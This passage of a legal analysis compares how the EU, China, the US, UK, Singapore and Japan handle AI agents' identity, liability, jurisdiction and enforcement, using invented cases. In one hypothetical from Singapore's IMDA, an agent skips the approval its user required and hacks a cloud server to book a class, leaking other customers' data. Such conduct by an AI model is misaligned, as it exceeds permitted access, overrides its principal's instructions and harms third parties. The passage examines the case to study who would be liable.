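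The builders choose between the designs by asking whom the principal has more reason to fear. If it is companies that collect and exploit data, escrow does better because companies never get the name. If it is the state, the user should hold her own credentials. They add that escrow is indefensible wherever courts do not effectively restrain the authority that traces people. They decline to say whether China's courts do, although the case for their system depends on it. An outsider deciding whether to trust the system would have to judge this without any record of how the authorities have used the system.

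EU law forbids issuers to track what people do with their credentials unless the user agrees, but the builders of a rival design point out that the EU's current technical design does not enforce this. The issuer's signature on a credential is the same every time the user shows it, so an issuer that got hold of a shop's records could recognise its own signature and work out where the user had been. This weakness follows from how the signatures work, so it does not depend on who points it out.

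Anna could not approve every disclosure by a busy agent, just as she could not approve every purchase, so she would have to set rules in advance, such as sharing her name only with shops that deliver goods. Her control would then depend on how well the agent interpreted those rules.

### Rights to withhold a name

American constitutional law protects anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled for a woman Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The majority reasoned that the state could punish fraud and libel directly, without making every author sign. In *Watchtower Bible v. Village of Stratton* (2002), the Court struck down a village rule requiring people to give their names and get a permit before canvassing door to door. But the majority suggested that the rule might have been acceptable as a protection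 against fraud if it had covered only commercial activity and fundraising.

The distinction matters for any American law requiring agents to register. A duty to register before buying or selling would probably be easier to defend in court than one to register before posting political comments, though no court has ruled on either. California's narrower 2019 bot law forbids people to use undisclosed bots to mislead Californians in order to sell them something or influence their vote. People can comply by disclosing that the bot is a bot, without naming anyone.

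Courts in the United States can still order an internet company to name an anonymous user. Some state courts first require the person suing to present evidence for the claim and to try to notify the user, who can then object. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court set such conditions for a company that wanted the names of people who had criticised it on a message board. Under the Chinese design, neither agency would notify the person traced, who might have no chance to object beforehand.

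The First Amendment restrains only the government, so an American shop may refuse to deal with an agent that won't name its principal. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies to shops, and it allows organisations to collect only the personal data that their purpose requires, a principle called data minimisation. In 2025 the Court of Justice applied this principle to the French railway's ticket website, which made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame", and held that the railway did not need a customer's title to sell a ticket.

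By the same reasoning, the French price-comparison site would struggle to justify demanding Anna's name before letting her agent read public prices. A seller delivering a camera does need a name and address. Under eIDAS, businesses also may not refuse a wallet user's pseudonym unless EU or national law requires identification. None of these rules helps the Singapore company conceal its identity, because the GDPR protects people, not companies.

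### Where the rules collide

None of these four jurisdictions has a general law requiring an agent to give its principal's name to everyone it deals with, so a duty to reveal a name would directly conflict with a duty to withhold it only in narrower cases. Suppose a retail group had a shop in France, and a foreign law required all the group's shops to record the name behind every agent. The GDPR lets companies process personal data to meet a legal obligation only if the obligation arises under EU or member state law, so the French shop could not rely on the foreign law. It would also have to accept pseudonyms from wallet users. It might ask for consent or show that it needed names to prevent fraud. If neither worked, it would have to break one law or the other.

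A Chinese credential creates the opposite problem. A foreign business may be legally required to identify its customer, as banks generally are, but the credential shows only that a verified person exists. Mei and the business could obey both countries' laws if she typed in her name herself. But the state's check would then be of little use to the business, which could not use the credential to confirm that the name was hers.

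Countries also disagree about who may verify a person's identity. The European rules are based on the view that only member states' authorities can establish identity with a high level of confidence, and the Chinese system relies on China's own ministry and registers. An agent that works in both places needs two credentials, and its principal needs a legal identity that each side can check. This is easier for companies, which can open a subsidiary in each place. Estonia's e-Residency programme also makes it easier for some individuals. Since 2014, it has issued state digital identities to people living abroad, who can use them to set up and run an Estonian company.

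Companies also have a global identifier, the Legal Entity Identifier, a code that links a firm to verified registry data and works in every country. But as *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* notes, it does not control what the firm has delegated. The Japanese seller could use it to identify the Singapore company, but not to check whether the company's agent was allowed to order a camera.

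National rules clash most over tracing, because a country that accepts a foreign credential does not gain the power to trace the user behind it. If Mei's agent damaged the Japanese seller's database, a Japanese court could not order SIC or the ministry to do anything. The seller would have to persuade a Chinese authority to start both steps. If Anna's agent harmed a shop in China, the Chinese authorities would have to ask Germany for help, since a European wallet has no mechanism for revealing a user who will not cooperate. The builders argue that a state with strong courts must refuse tracing requests from a state without them unless the requests meet the first state's standards of due process. They predict that the agent economy will split between these two groups of states.

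Accepting a foreign credential can also mean accepting foreign decisions about who may trade. If a Japanese shop relied on the Chinese credential and SIC blocked Mei's reference number, the shop's software would reject her agents, even if she had broken no Japanese law. The shop could serve her anyway, but then it would be trading with an agent that nobody vouched for.

The EU's and China's labelling rules differ, but their texts do not show that a company obeying the EU's rules would breach China's. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and to mark AI-generated content in a machine-detectable form. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of generated content and a hidden label in the file's metadata containing the provider's name or code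 and a content number.

A company can put both marks on the same file, because neither law forbids the other's label. China prohibits maliciously removing or altering labels, but Article 50 doesn't require anyone to do either. The hidden label identifies the provider, not the user, so it would seldom reveal personal data. The Chinese measures let a provider supply content without the visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, but the provider must then keep records, including who received the content, for at least six months. If the user is in Germany, the provider would need a justification under the GDPR for keeping those records. It can avoid this problem by not offering content without the visible label there.

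## Who is liable for an agent's acts in different countries

Suppose the Japanese seller has traced the malformed message to Anna, the Singapore company and the American developer, and wants one of them to pay the €50,000 repair bill. It has no contract with any of them, so it depends on tort law, which has two main forms of liability. Under fault liability, the victim has to show that someone was careless. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to show carelessness but usually has to show something else, such as a defect in a product.

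Legal systems combine these routes differently, which is easiest to see by applying each system's law to the same corrupted database, as if that law governed the whole case.

### When a company's AI misleads its own customer

Victims have the easiest case when a company's AI system misleads one of the company's own customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot answered that a passenger could buy a normal ticket and claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page of the airline's website ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

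British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It held that the airline owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars, plus interest and fees.

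The decision does not bind other courts, and it is of limited help to the Japanese seller because Moffatt was a customer and the duty of care came from that relationship. The seller has never dealt with the Singapore company and did not rely on anything the company's agent said.

### The United States

American employers usually pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow, does not support a similar claim by the seller against Anna or the Singapore company. It treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, not as an agent in the legal sense, even when the program malfunctions in a way that nobody expected. People whose tools cause damage generally pay only if they were careless or the tool was defective.

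To win in negligence, the seller must show that a defendant owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would, and so caused the damage. Anna asked a shopping agent for prices, which was probably not careless. The seller has a stronger claim against the Singapore company, for example if the company never tested what its agent sends to shops' servers. The seller could also sue the developer over poor safety testing, but it would have to show that the malformed message came from the model and not from the deployer's software around it.

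A defendant might argue that the agent caused the harm on its own. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars this defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system, which here includes the developer, the Singapore company and Anna. The law does not make any of them liable. They can still argue that their conduct did not cause the damage, that the damage was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. For example, the developer could not argue that the agent decided to send the message, but could argue that no reasonable developer would have expected a price request to corrupt a database. The two arguments can rest on much the same evidence, and courts will have to decide how far the second may go.

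Another obstacle is that American courts often refuse compensation in negligence cases for purely financial loss, meaning loss without injury to a person or damage to property. In insurance cases, they have disagreed about whether data loss is physical damage. If a court decided it is not, the seller could lose even if the defendant was careless.

Most American states also impose strict liability for defective products, and businesses and bystanders can often sue under it. But states disagree about whether software is a product. The same gambling app counted as a product in one state but not in another, according to an abstract by the legal scholar Mindy Duffourc reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026). In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed over the app's design, but not over the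 ideas expressed in it.

Duffourc adds that the test for defects suits AI poorly even where the law treats software as a product. The test is designed for things in a fixed condition, such as a ladder with a cracked rung, whereas the problem with an AI component may lie in how it behaves. Fault law has standards for judging the behaviour of people and companies, but product law has none for judging the behaviour of a product.

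These rules come mostly from the states. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a law such as AB 316. In Congress, senators from both parties have pushed to hold the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable when someone misuses them. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, they argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents.

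### The European Union

The EU has gone furthest towards strict liability. Its Product Liability Directive (2024) treats software, expressly including AI systems, as a product, whether people install it or use it online. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to cover older products. But if an agent changes substantially, through its maker's update or through continued learning, it counts as newly supplied from that moment.

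None of this helps the Japanese seller, because only natural persons can claim. The directive also excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for work, even if the owner uses that data privately too. The drafters said they excluded this data to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

If the same message had also wiped the family photos on the home server of Luc, an invented private person in France, he could claim the cost of restoring them unless he had a free backup. If he also used the server for freelance work, he could claim for damage to the machine but not for lost client files. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so Anna could not use it to recover €900 for a camera she never wanted.

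Luc could sue several companies:

- The Singapore company, as the manufacturer of the agent.
- The American developer, if the model was defective and made the agent defective.
- The importer, or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, when the manufacturer is outside the EU.
- A distributor that fails, within a month of Luc's request, to name a responsible company in the EU or its own supplier. Some online platforms fall under the same rule.

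An agent that Anna downloads straight from Singapore may have no importer or representative in the EU. Luc could then claim only against the foreign companies, unless an app store or similar platform met the conditions for liability. Anna is not on the list of parties who can be liable because she only used the agent. A company that built an agent for its own business could be on the list, since the definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use.

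Luc has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Once he has made his claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the law required the product to keep an activity log and the log is missing. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, Luc needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and he does not have to explain how the AI works.

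Under the directive, a company also cannot avoid liability through its terms of service or because a hacker exploited a weakness in its product. A manufacturer cannot use the defence that a defect arose after the sale if the defect came from software still under its control. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

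A company can still avoid liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed this defence. Agent makers will probably rely on it heavily. A court would then have to reconcile the defence with the preamble, and could reason that the defect was the agent's known tendency to behave unpredictably, not the particular malformed message.

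Luc has three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. That period cannot start while nobody could reasonably have found out whose agent it was. But claims for damage to property or data expire ten years after the product reached the market, even if nobody has traced the agent.

Member states must write the directive into national law, and people generally cannot rely on a directive itself against a private company. Germany's new law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Until Austria passes a law, its courts can give effect to the directive only by interpreting existing law in line with it, as far as the wording allows.

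For business victims, liability depends on each country's tort law. German law requires fault, and German appeal courts have treated the deletion of data as damage to the medium that stored it, which would help the seller. French law makes people liable, even without fault, for damage caused by things they use, direct and control. Whether software counts as such a thing is disputed. If it does, the Singapore company could be liable, and perhaps Anna could too. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped businesses and consumers prove fault by letting courts order disclosure and presume causation in some cases, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

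### England and Wales

The UK has no statute on liability for AI agents. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, lawyers and technology specialists, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement on how existing law would apply. It covers only harms that nobody caused deliberately. The statement is not binding, but courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets.

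The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that English courts can already decide who is liable for an AI's acts using contract, negligence and product liability law, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026). In its draft statement, described in HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, the taskforce took the view that nobody is vicariously liable for the AI itself in the way an employer is for an employee. An employer would still be liable for an employee who used an agent carelessly.

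According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce expects that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes while operating that way. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* adds that a developer could be liable for creating a "source of danger", and that supplying updates could support a finding that an application's developer had taken on a duty of care. The Singapore company might therefore increase its exposure by maintaining its agent well, but it would risk a different negligence claim if it stopped its updates.

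The seller would face the same difficulty over its type of loss as in America, because English negligence law rarely compensates purely financial loss between strangers. The Court of Appeal held in *Your Response v Datateam* (2014) that an electronic database cannot be physically possessed. The case concerned a creditor who wanted to keep a database until a customer paid, so it does not settle whether corrupting one is physical damage, but it doesn't help the seller.

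Britain's strict product liability law, written in 1987 for tangible goods, protects private property. In October 2026 the Law Commission proposed in *Product liability* to extend it to software and AI systems, to lost data and to property that people use partly for work. Purely business property would apparently stay outside the law, as in the EU. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government has also promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. That consultation could matter more than the Law Commission's to a business whose database an agent has damaged.

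The competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators cooperate through a forum called DRCF. Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), explains how existing rules apply to personal AI agents. In November they published a joint letter to ministers (DRCF, 2026) setting out what they expect of firms that sell such agents. A regulator can punish a firm for breaking its rules, but the seller would normally have to go to court to get its €50,000.

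### Singapore

Singapore's digital economy regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), brought together more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and industry representatives to discuss liability for AI agents' acts. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) records their discussions and makes no policy recommendations. Most participants thought that existing contract and negligence law could handle many cases. Singapore's strict product liability rules cover only narrow categories of consumer goods and do not cover losses from AI, so the Japanese seller would have to prove negligence.

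The group tested the law on an invented case. Alice tells her assistant to book a popular class that opens at midnight. Her card details are in a file on a cloud provider's server, which is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it. The hack prolongs the downtime and makes other customers' files public, and criminals use the leaked data. Alice had told the agent to ask before any sensitive step. Its recorded reasoning shows that it considered asking her but did not, because it assumed she was asleep and thought the class might fill up.

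The provider and the people whose data leaked would have difficulty at every stage of a negligence claim:

1. *Duty.* The company that supplied the assistant may not have been close enough to these victims to owe them a duty. Otherwise it would owe one to the whole world.
2. *Breach.* The developer could have trained the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and the supplier could have tested it and added human approvals. Nobody knows how much of this is enough.
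3. *Causation.* The hack may have resulted from the model, the supplier's design and Alice's instructions together. The agent's recorded reasoning is useful evidence, but it may not accurately reflect how the model reached its decision.
4. *Foreseeability.* The type of harm must have been foreseeable, though not the exact way it happened. Hacking may be too extreme a step for an assistant that books restaurants.

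Some members replied that people already know agents act unexpectedly, so anyone who builds or uses one can foresee that it might cause some unexpected harm. Others objected that this would make almost anything foreseeable unless the type of harm is defined. IMDA accepts that the hack could happen even if each company took reasonable care. In that case, nobody would be liable under negligence, and the victims would bear the loss.

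The Japanese seller would do better on foreseeability than the hacked cloud provider, because a company whose agent sends messages to shops' servers can foresee that a faulty message might damage data. Singapore's courts also apply the same basic duty test to financial loss as to physical damage, so the seller would not first have to prove that a database is property. It would still have to show that the Singapore company owed a duty to shops it had never dealt with.

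Singapore's courts have also decided whose knowledge matters when software acts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a technical failure led trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program and upheld the trades. The dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader would have recognised an obvious error. Programmers know roughly what fixed rules will do, but an agent may make choices that its programmer never considered. The majority's test could then let companies avoid responsibility because their agent was unpredictable.

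### China and Japan

Under China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, people who harm another's civil rights or interests through fault must compensate them, and producers are strictly liable for harm caused by defective products. Neither rule excludes business victims. The seller's burden of proof therefore depends on whether an agent is a product or a service.

In a case publicised in January 2026, a chatbot gave a user false information about a university and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court treated the chatbot as a service, applied fault liability and dismissed the claim. It reasoned that an AI system is not a legal person, that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company, and that the company had taken reasonable care. Air Canada, by contrast, had to honour its chatbot's mistake. One reason for the different outcomes is that Air Canada's chatbot was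 answering questions about the airline's own fares, while the Chinese one was a general chatbot answering questions about a university. A Chinese court may reach a different result for an agent that takes actions for its users.

The damage happened in Japan, where the Product Liability Act covers manufactured or processed movable things but not software on its own. The seller would have to prove fault in its home country too.

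### Where the answers leave gaps and overlaps

The table compares the seller's position in each system. The EU has two rows because the directive excludes the seller but national law does not.

| System | Likeliest defendant | What the seller must prove | Defence specifically barred | Does the €50,000 count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (California) | Deployer, possibly developer | Carelessness and causation, or a defect if software is a product | That the AI acted autonomously | Uncertain |
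| EU directive | None for a business | Not applicable; a private victim proves a defect with the help of presumptions | Contract terms, a hacker's involvement, later defects in software the maker controls | No |
| Germany, national law | Deployer | Fault and causation | None specific to AI | Probably |
| England and Wales | Deployer or, with more autonomy, developer | Carelessness and causation | None specific to AI | Uncertain |
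| Singapore | Deployer | Duty, carelessness and causation | None specific to AI | Yes, if there is a duty |
| China | Deployer | Fault, if the agent is a service | None specific to AI | Probably |

These differences can leave the seller with nothing even if everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose the seller sues the developer in England and the deployer in Singapore. The developer persuades the English court that its model was sound and that the deployer connected it badly to shops' servers. In Singapore, the deployer shows that it tested the agent as carefully as other companies do and that the fault came from the model. Each court could decide reasonably under its own law while assuming that the other defendant was responsible. A single court could compare the two accounts, but the seller may not be able to sue both companies in the same court.

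In other cases two parties are liable at once. If Luc proves that a defect in the model made the agent defective, he can recover everything from either the Singapore company or the American developer under the European Union directive. Whoever pays can seek a share from the other. The directive stops companies from limiting what they owe Luc, but generally does not restrict their contracts with each other. If the developer's standard terms cap what it owes its customers, the Singapore company may have to pay most of the compensation for a fault in the developer's model. The directive also lets a company that builds a small firm's software into its product agree in advance not to seek repayment from that firm.

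When separate careless acts combine to cause one loss, China's Civil Code generally makes each party pay only its own share, or an equal share if a court cannot determine the shares. A victim who can collect from only one of two liable foreign companies might therefore recover half the loss under Chinese law, but all of it under the EU's rules.

### Strict liability or fault

The case for strict liability rests on who can best bear and prevent the loss. To prove negligence, a victim abroad would need evidence about training, testing and software design that companies hold in several countries. Strict liability removes most of the argument about whether these companies took enough care. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that courts applying negligence law consider whether people took care in what they did, but seldom whether they should have done it less often. A company that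 tests its agent properly therefore has no reason under negligence to consider how many thousands of shops the agent contacts each day, whereas under strict liability every extra contact could add to the damages it owes.

Supporters of fault liability object that strict liability has traditionally covered dangerous activities or products with a limited range of uses. An agent can send messages anywhere, so its maker could face claims of unknown size from unknown people and might stay out of some markets. Some members of IMDA's group compared a misbehaving agent to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the English case in which a mill owner had to pay when water from his reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. Others doubted that a shopping assistant is dangerous in that sense.

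The size of possible claims is a problem, but a legislator can address it without requiring proof of fault. The law can cap the amount, limit strict liability to high-risk uses, or cover only victims whom the agent contacts directly. IMDA's group discussed limits of these kinds, including one set at one or two steps from the agent. A one-step limit would cover the Japanese seller, since the agent wrote to its server, but not a customer who lost money because the shop closed for repairs.

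Strict liability treats careful and careless companies alike, but it still gives them a reason to take care, because a careful company has fewer accidents to pay for. The objection that it discourages care is stronger for users. If the deployer always pays, Anna has less reason to supervise her agent or set sensible limits. The EU reduces compensation when the victim was at fault, but that doesn't address a careless user who harms someone else. A court could still hold that user liable for negligence and let the deployer recover part of the money.

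In most countries anyone can sue for fault, including the businesses that strict liability regimes often exclude. The Japanese seller would gain nothing from a stricter EU directive that still covered only private people. Shifting the burden of proof would help it more, because a company whose agent damaged a stranger's system would then have to show that it had taken care. IMDA's group mentioned presumptions of fault like this as an alternative to strict liability. Careful companies would still have a defence but would have to produce the evidence for it, and the seller would still lose if every company involved could show that it had been careful.

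## Which court hears the case and whose law it applies

The Japanese seller may have to prove carelessness, and Anna may owe €900 for the camera, depending on which country's law applies. Each country has its own rules, called private international law, for choosing that law. Its courts follow those rules wherever the parties live, so the result can depend on where someone sues. The court first decides whether it has jurisdiction over the defendant, then chooses the applicable law and gives judgment. If the loser has no property in that country, the winner has to ask a court elsewhere to enforce the judgment.

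### The camera order

Suppose Anna refuses to pay and the seller sues her. In the EU, the Brussels Ia Regulation (2012) determines which courts may hear civil cases, and its basic rule is that a claimant sues in the country where the defendant lives. A German court can therefore hear the case. A Japanese court probably cannot, because Japan's Code of Civil Procedure generally requires a business to sue a consumer in the consumer's home country. A clause in the shop's terms naming a Tokyo court would not change this unless Anna relied on it.

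If Anna has already paid and wants her money back, Brussels Ia lets her sue the seller in Germany, provided the seller "directs" its business there. Otherwise she would probably have to sue in Japan.

The applicable law can also depend on whether the seller directs its business to the buyer's country. Under the Rome I Regulation (2008), which covers contracts, the buyer and seller may choose a law, and if they don't, the law of the seller's country governs a sale. But if the seller directs its business to Germany, German law governs a German consumer's purchase by default, and a clause choosing Japanese law cannot remove the protections that German law guarantees her. One of these is the right to cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery, whereas Japan's mail-order rules let a shop exclude returns by saying so in its advertising.

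In *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that a website does not target a country merely because people there can open it. Judges look for signs such as a foreign language or currency, an international dialling code or paid search advertising abroad. In *Emrek* (2013), the court held that the targeting need not have caused the purchase, so Anna could rely on the shop's targeting of her country even if her agent found the shop some other way.

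These signs are less informative when the customer is an agent. An agent can read a Japanese page and convert yen, so a shop that writes only for Japanese readers may receive German orders without trying to. Publishing delivery prices for Germany would still be good evidence of targeting. It is less clear whether a catalogue made for agents everywhere targets every country.

A UN treaty, the CISG, gives businesses a common set of sales rules. UNCITRAL (2026), the UN's commission on international trade law, lists Germany, Japan and Singapore among its parties. The treaty excludes goods bought for personal use, unless the seller neither knew nor should have known about that use. If an agent ordered without revealing whether its principal was a consumer, a shop could try to argue that the treaty applies. But the treaty does not settle whether the agent had authority to buy.

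Rome I also excludes that question, so a German court would turn to a German statute written for human agents and companies. Depending on the circumstances, the statute applies the law of the place where the agent lives or where it uses its authority. Software has no residence, but if the seller cannot tell where the agent used its authority, the law of the principal's home country applies, which for Anna is German law. If the court instead treats the agent as Anna's tool, the dispute is about whether she consented. Under Rome I, this generally depends on the law that would govern the contract if it existed, which could be Japanese law, unless judging her conduct by that law would be unreasonable. Whether the court treats the software as an agent or a tool could therefore change which law applies.

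### The corrupted database in four courts

The seller's €50,000 claim is harder to place because it has no contract with the Singapore company. It could try four courts.

**Japan.** Japanese courts accept claims against foreign defendants for harm that occurs in Japan, unless harm there was not ordinarily foreseeable. Japan's statute on applicable law has a similar test, and Japanese law applies if the harm was foreseeable. The Singapore company left the choice of shop to its agent, but a company that sells an agent for searching foreign shops can foresee that a faulty message might reach one in Japan. The harm was therefore probably foreseeable under both tests.

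The seller can sue Anna in Germany, but Brussels Ia largely leaves claims against companies outside the EU to each member state's own rules. Its rule on adding co-defendants covers only defendants domiciled in the EU, so the seller cannot use a claim against Anna to bring in the Singapore company. German courts accept claims over wrongful acts or injuries in Germany, and the company may have done nothing there. They can also accept a case because a defendant has assets in Germany, possibly including fees that German customers owe it, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice has required some further link to the country since 1991.

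If a German court did accept the case, it would use the Rome II Regulation (2007). The general rule points to the country where the damage occurs, wherever the careless act took place, which means Japan. Rome II has a separate rule for defective products, which works through a list:

1. The law of the victim's home country applies if the product was on sale there.
2. Otherwise, the law of the country where the buyer acquired it applies, if it was on sale there.
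3. Otherwise, the law of the country where the damage occurred applies, if it was on sale there.

The producer can avoid all three if it could not reasonably foresee sales of such a product in that country, and its own country's law then applies. Suppose the Singapore company sells its agent in Germany but not in Japan. The general rule would lead to Japanese law, and the product rule to German law because Anna acquired the agent in Germany. The seller might prefer German law, under which its loss would probably count as damage. It is debatable whether the product rule covers an online agent, and whether Anna's purchase counts when someone else is the victim.

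For Luc, the private person in France who lost his family photos, the product rule could lead to French law if the agent was on sale in France. He would then benefit from the new EU rules on defective software. He would also find a court more easily, because the French Civil Code lets French nationals sue foreign defendants in France, and Brussels Ia extends this right to anyone domiciled there. But courts outside the EU may refuse to enforce a judgment if the French court's only basis for jurisdiction was the claimant's nationality or home.

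Singapore's High Court has jurisdiction over companies incorporated in Singapore, although it can pause the case if a court elsewhere is clearly more appropriate. The law is less favourable to the seller. In *Rickshaw Investments* (2007), Singapore's Court of Appeal kept the double actionability rule, under which a claim over a foreign tort must normally succeed under both Singapore law and the law of the place where the tort happened. The seller would have to prove fault under Japanese law and a duty of care under Singapore law. Judges can make exceptions, and they could also decide that the tort happened in Singapore because the company failed to test the agent there, in which case only Singapore law would apply.

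**California.** The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014) that a state's courts can generally hear claims unconnected with the state only against a company that is "at home" there, which normally means it is incorporated or has its headquarters in the state. If the American developer has its headquarters in California, the seller can sue it there. Against any other company, the claim must relate to contacts that the company deliberately made with the state. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Court stopped a worker injured by a British manufacturer's machine from suing the manufacturer in New Jersey, because it had not targeted that state. The Singapore company's only link with California may be its contract for the model, so California courts would probably have no jurisdiction over it.

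The answer could differ if the damaged database were in California. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a federal appeals court let a Californian shopper sue the Canadian company Shopify in California for allegedly putting tracking software on a device it knew was in the state. The American tests depend on whether the company made a deliberate choice, but here the agent chooses which shops to contact. *Briskin* could help a victim if the company's system had the shop's location before sending the message. If the agent contacted the shop without checking where it was, the company would have a better argument under *Nicastro*.

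A judge can also dismiss the case against the developer if another country's courts are much better suited to hear it. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the Supreme Court gave less weight to a foreign claimant's choice of an American court. Here, the seller, its logs and its witnesses are all in Japan. Judges often dismiss only if the defendant accepts the foreign court's jurisdiction, which would make the foreign judgment easier to enforce.

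If the Californian court kept the case, it would compare the two laws. If they agree on the disputed point, it would normally apply Californian law. If they differ, it would ask which government's policy would be harmed more if its law were not applied.

### Enforcing the judgment in another country

Singapore's courts can enforce a foreign judgment for a fixed sum if the defendant was present in the foreign country or submitted to its court. Causing damage in Japan is not enough, and using an agent to send messages there is unlikely to count as presence, because English and Singapore courts have looked for something like a fixed place of business. If the company ignores the Japanese case, the seller may win by default and still be unable to collect in Singapore.

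German courts instead check whether the Japanese court would have had jurisdiction if German rules had applied in Japan, and damage in Japan is enough to meet those rules. The seller could therefore win in Japan and collect fees that German customers owe the Singapore company, even if a German court would have refused to hear the original case. California courts can also recognise Japanese money judgments if they find that the Japanese court had an acceptable basis for jurisdiction over the defendant.

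Treaties reduce these differences for some countries. The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental organisation, has two conventions on the subject. The 2005 convention, which excludes consumer contracts, requires courts to respect a contract clause that names one court exclusively and to enforce that court's judgments. According to HSF Kramer's *Hague 2019 judgments convention comes into force in UK* (2025), the convention's members include all EU states, the UK, Singapore, Switzerland and Mexico. Monaco joined in March 2026, bringing the total to 38 states and the EU, according to Conflict of Laws' *HCCH Monthly Update March 2026* (2026). Japan and the United States are not members.

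The 2019 convention covers many judgments where there is no such clause. It applies in the EU except Denmark, and in the UK, Ukraine and Uruguay. Albania, Montenegro and Andorra followed in 2026, and Kosovo has ratified both this convention and the 2005 one (HCCH, *Kosovo ratifies the 2005 Choice of Court and 2019 Judgments Conventions*). The United States had signed but not ratified the 2019 convention by July 2025, according to a British ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025). Japan and Singapore have not joined it.

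Membership might not help the Japanese seller. HCCH's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019) requires a judgment to have one of several listed connections with the country that issued it. For harm outside a contract, the relevant connection covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and the act that directly caused the harm must have happened in that country. The seller would have to persuade a court that a database is tangible property and that the company's careless act took place in Japan.

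| Court | Whom the seller could sue there | Law the court would probably apply | Where the seller could collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Anna; the Singapore company only with a further link to Germany | Japanese, or German under the product rule | Germany and other EU states |
| Japan | The Singapore company, possibly the developer | Japanese | Japan, Germany, possibly California |
| Singapore | The Singapore company | Japanese and Singapore law together, with exceptions | Singapore |
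| California | The developer, if it is based there | Californian or Japanese | The United States |

If the Singapore company has most of its money at home, suing in Singapore is probably the seller's best choice, even though the law there is harder to satisfy. The seller would have to sue the developer separately in California. HCCH is working on a convention about parallel proceedings, meaning related cases in different countries. According to Conflict of Laws, HCCH consulted the public on a draft from November 2025 to January 2026.

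### A model law on automated contracts

Which country's law applies to a camera order would matter less if countries treated agents' contracts alike. In 2024 UNCITRAL adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can copy into their own legislation. Kern, in *From Code to Consent*, argues that UNCITRAL's earlier e-commerce texts don't deal adequately with AI's autonomy. The Model Law expressly covers systems whose behaviour is not fixed in advance, and under it a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it.

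Article 7 attributes a system's actions to a person. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for this, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected result is not enough to prevent attribution. According to the official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), courts should look for the person with the strongest link to the action. They can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, and that person need not have known about each step.

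Anna could argue that she used the agent to look up prices, not to buy. Some factors favor attributing the order to the Singapore company, which set the agent's limits and may earn a commission on sales. But the model law does not cover the conduct of firms that supply a system as a service, and it leaves the user's claims against them to other law. A court might therefore attribute the order to Anna and leave her to claim against the company separately.

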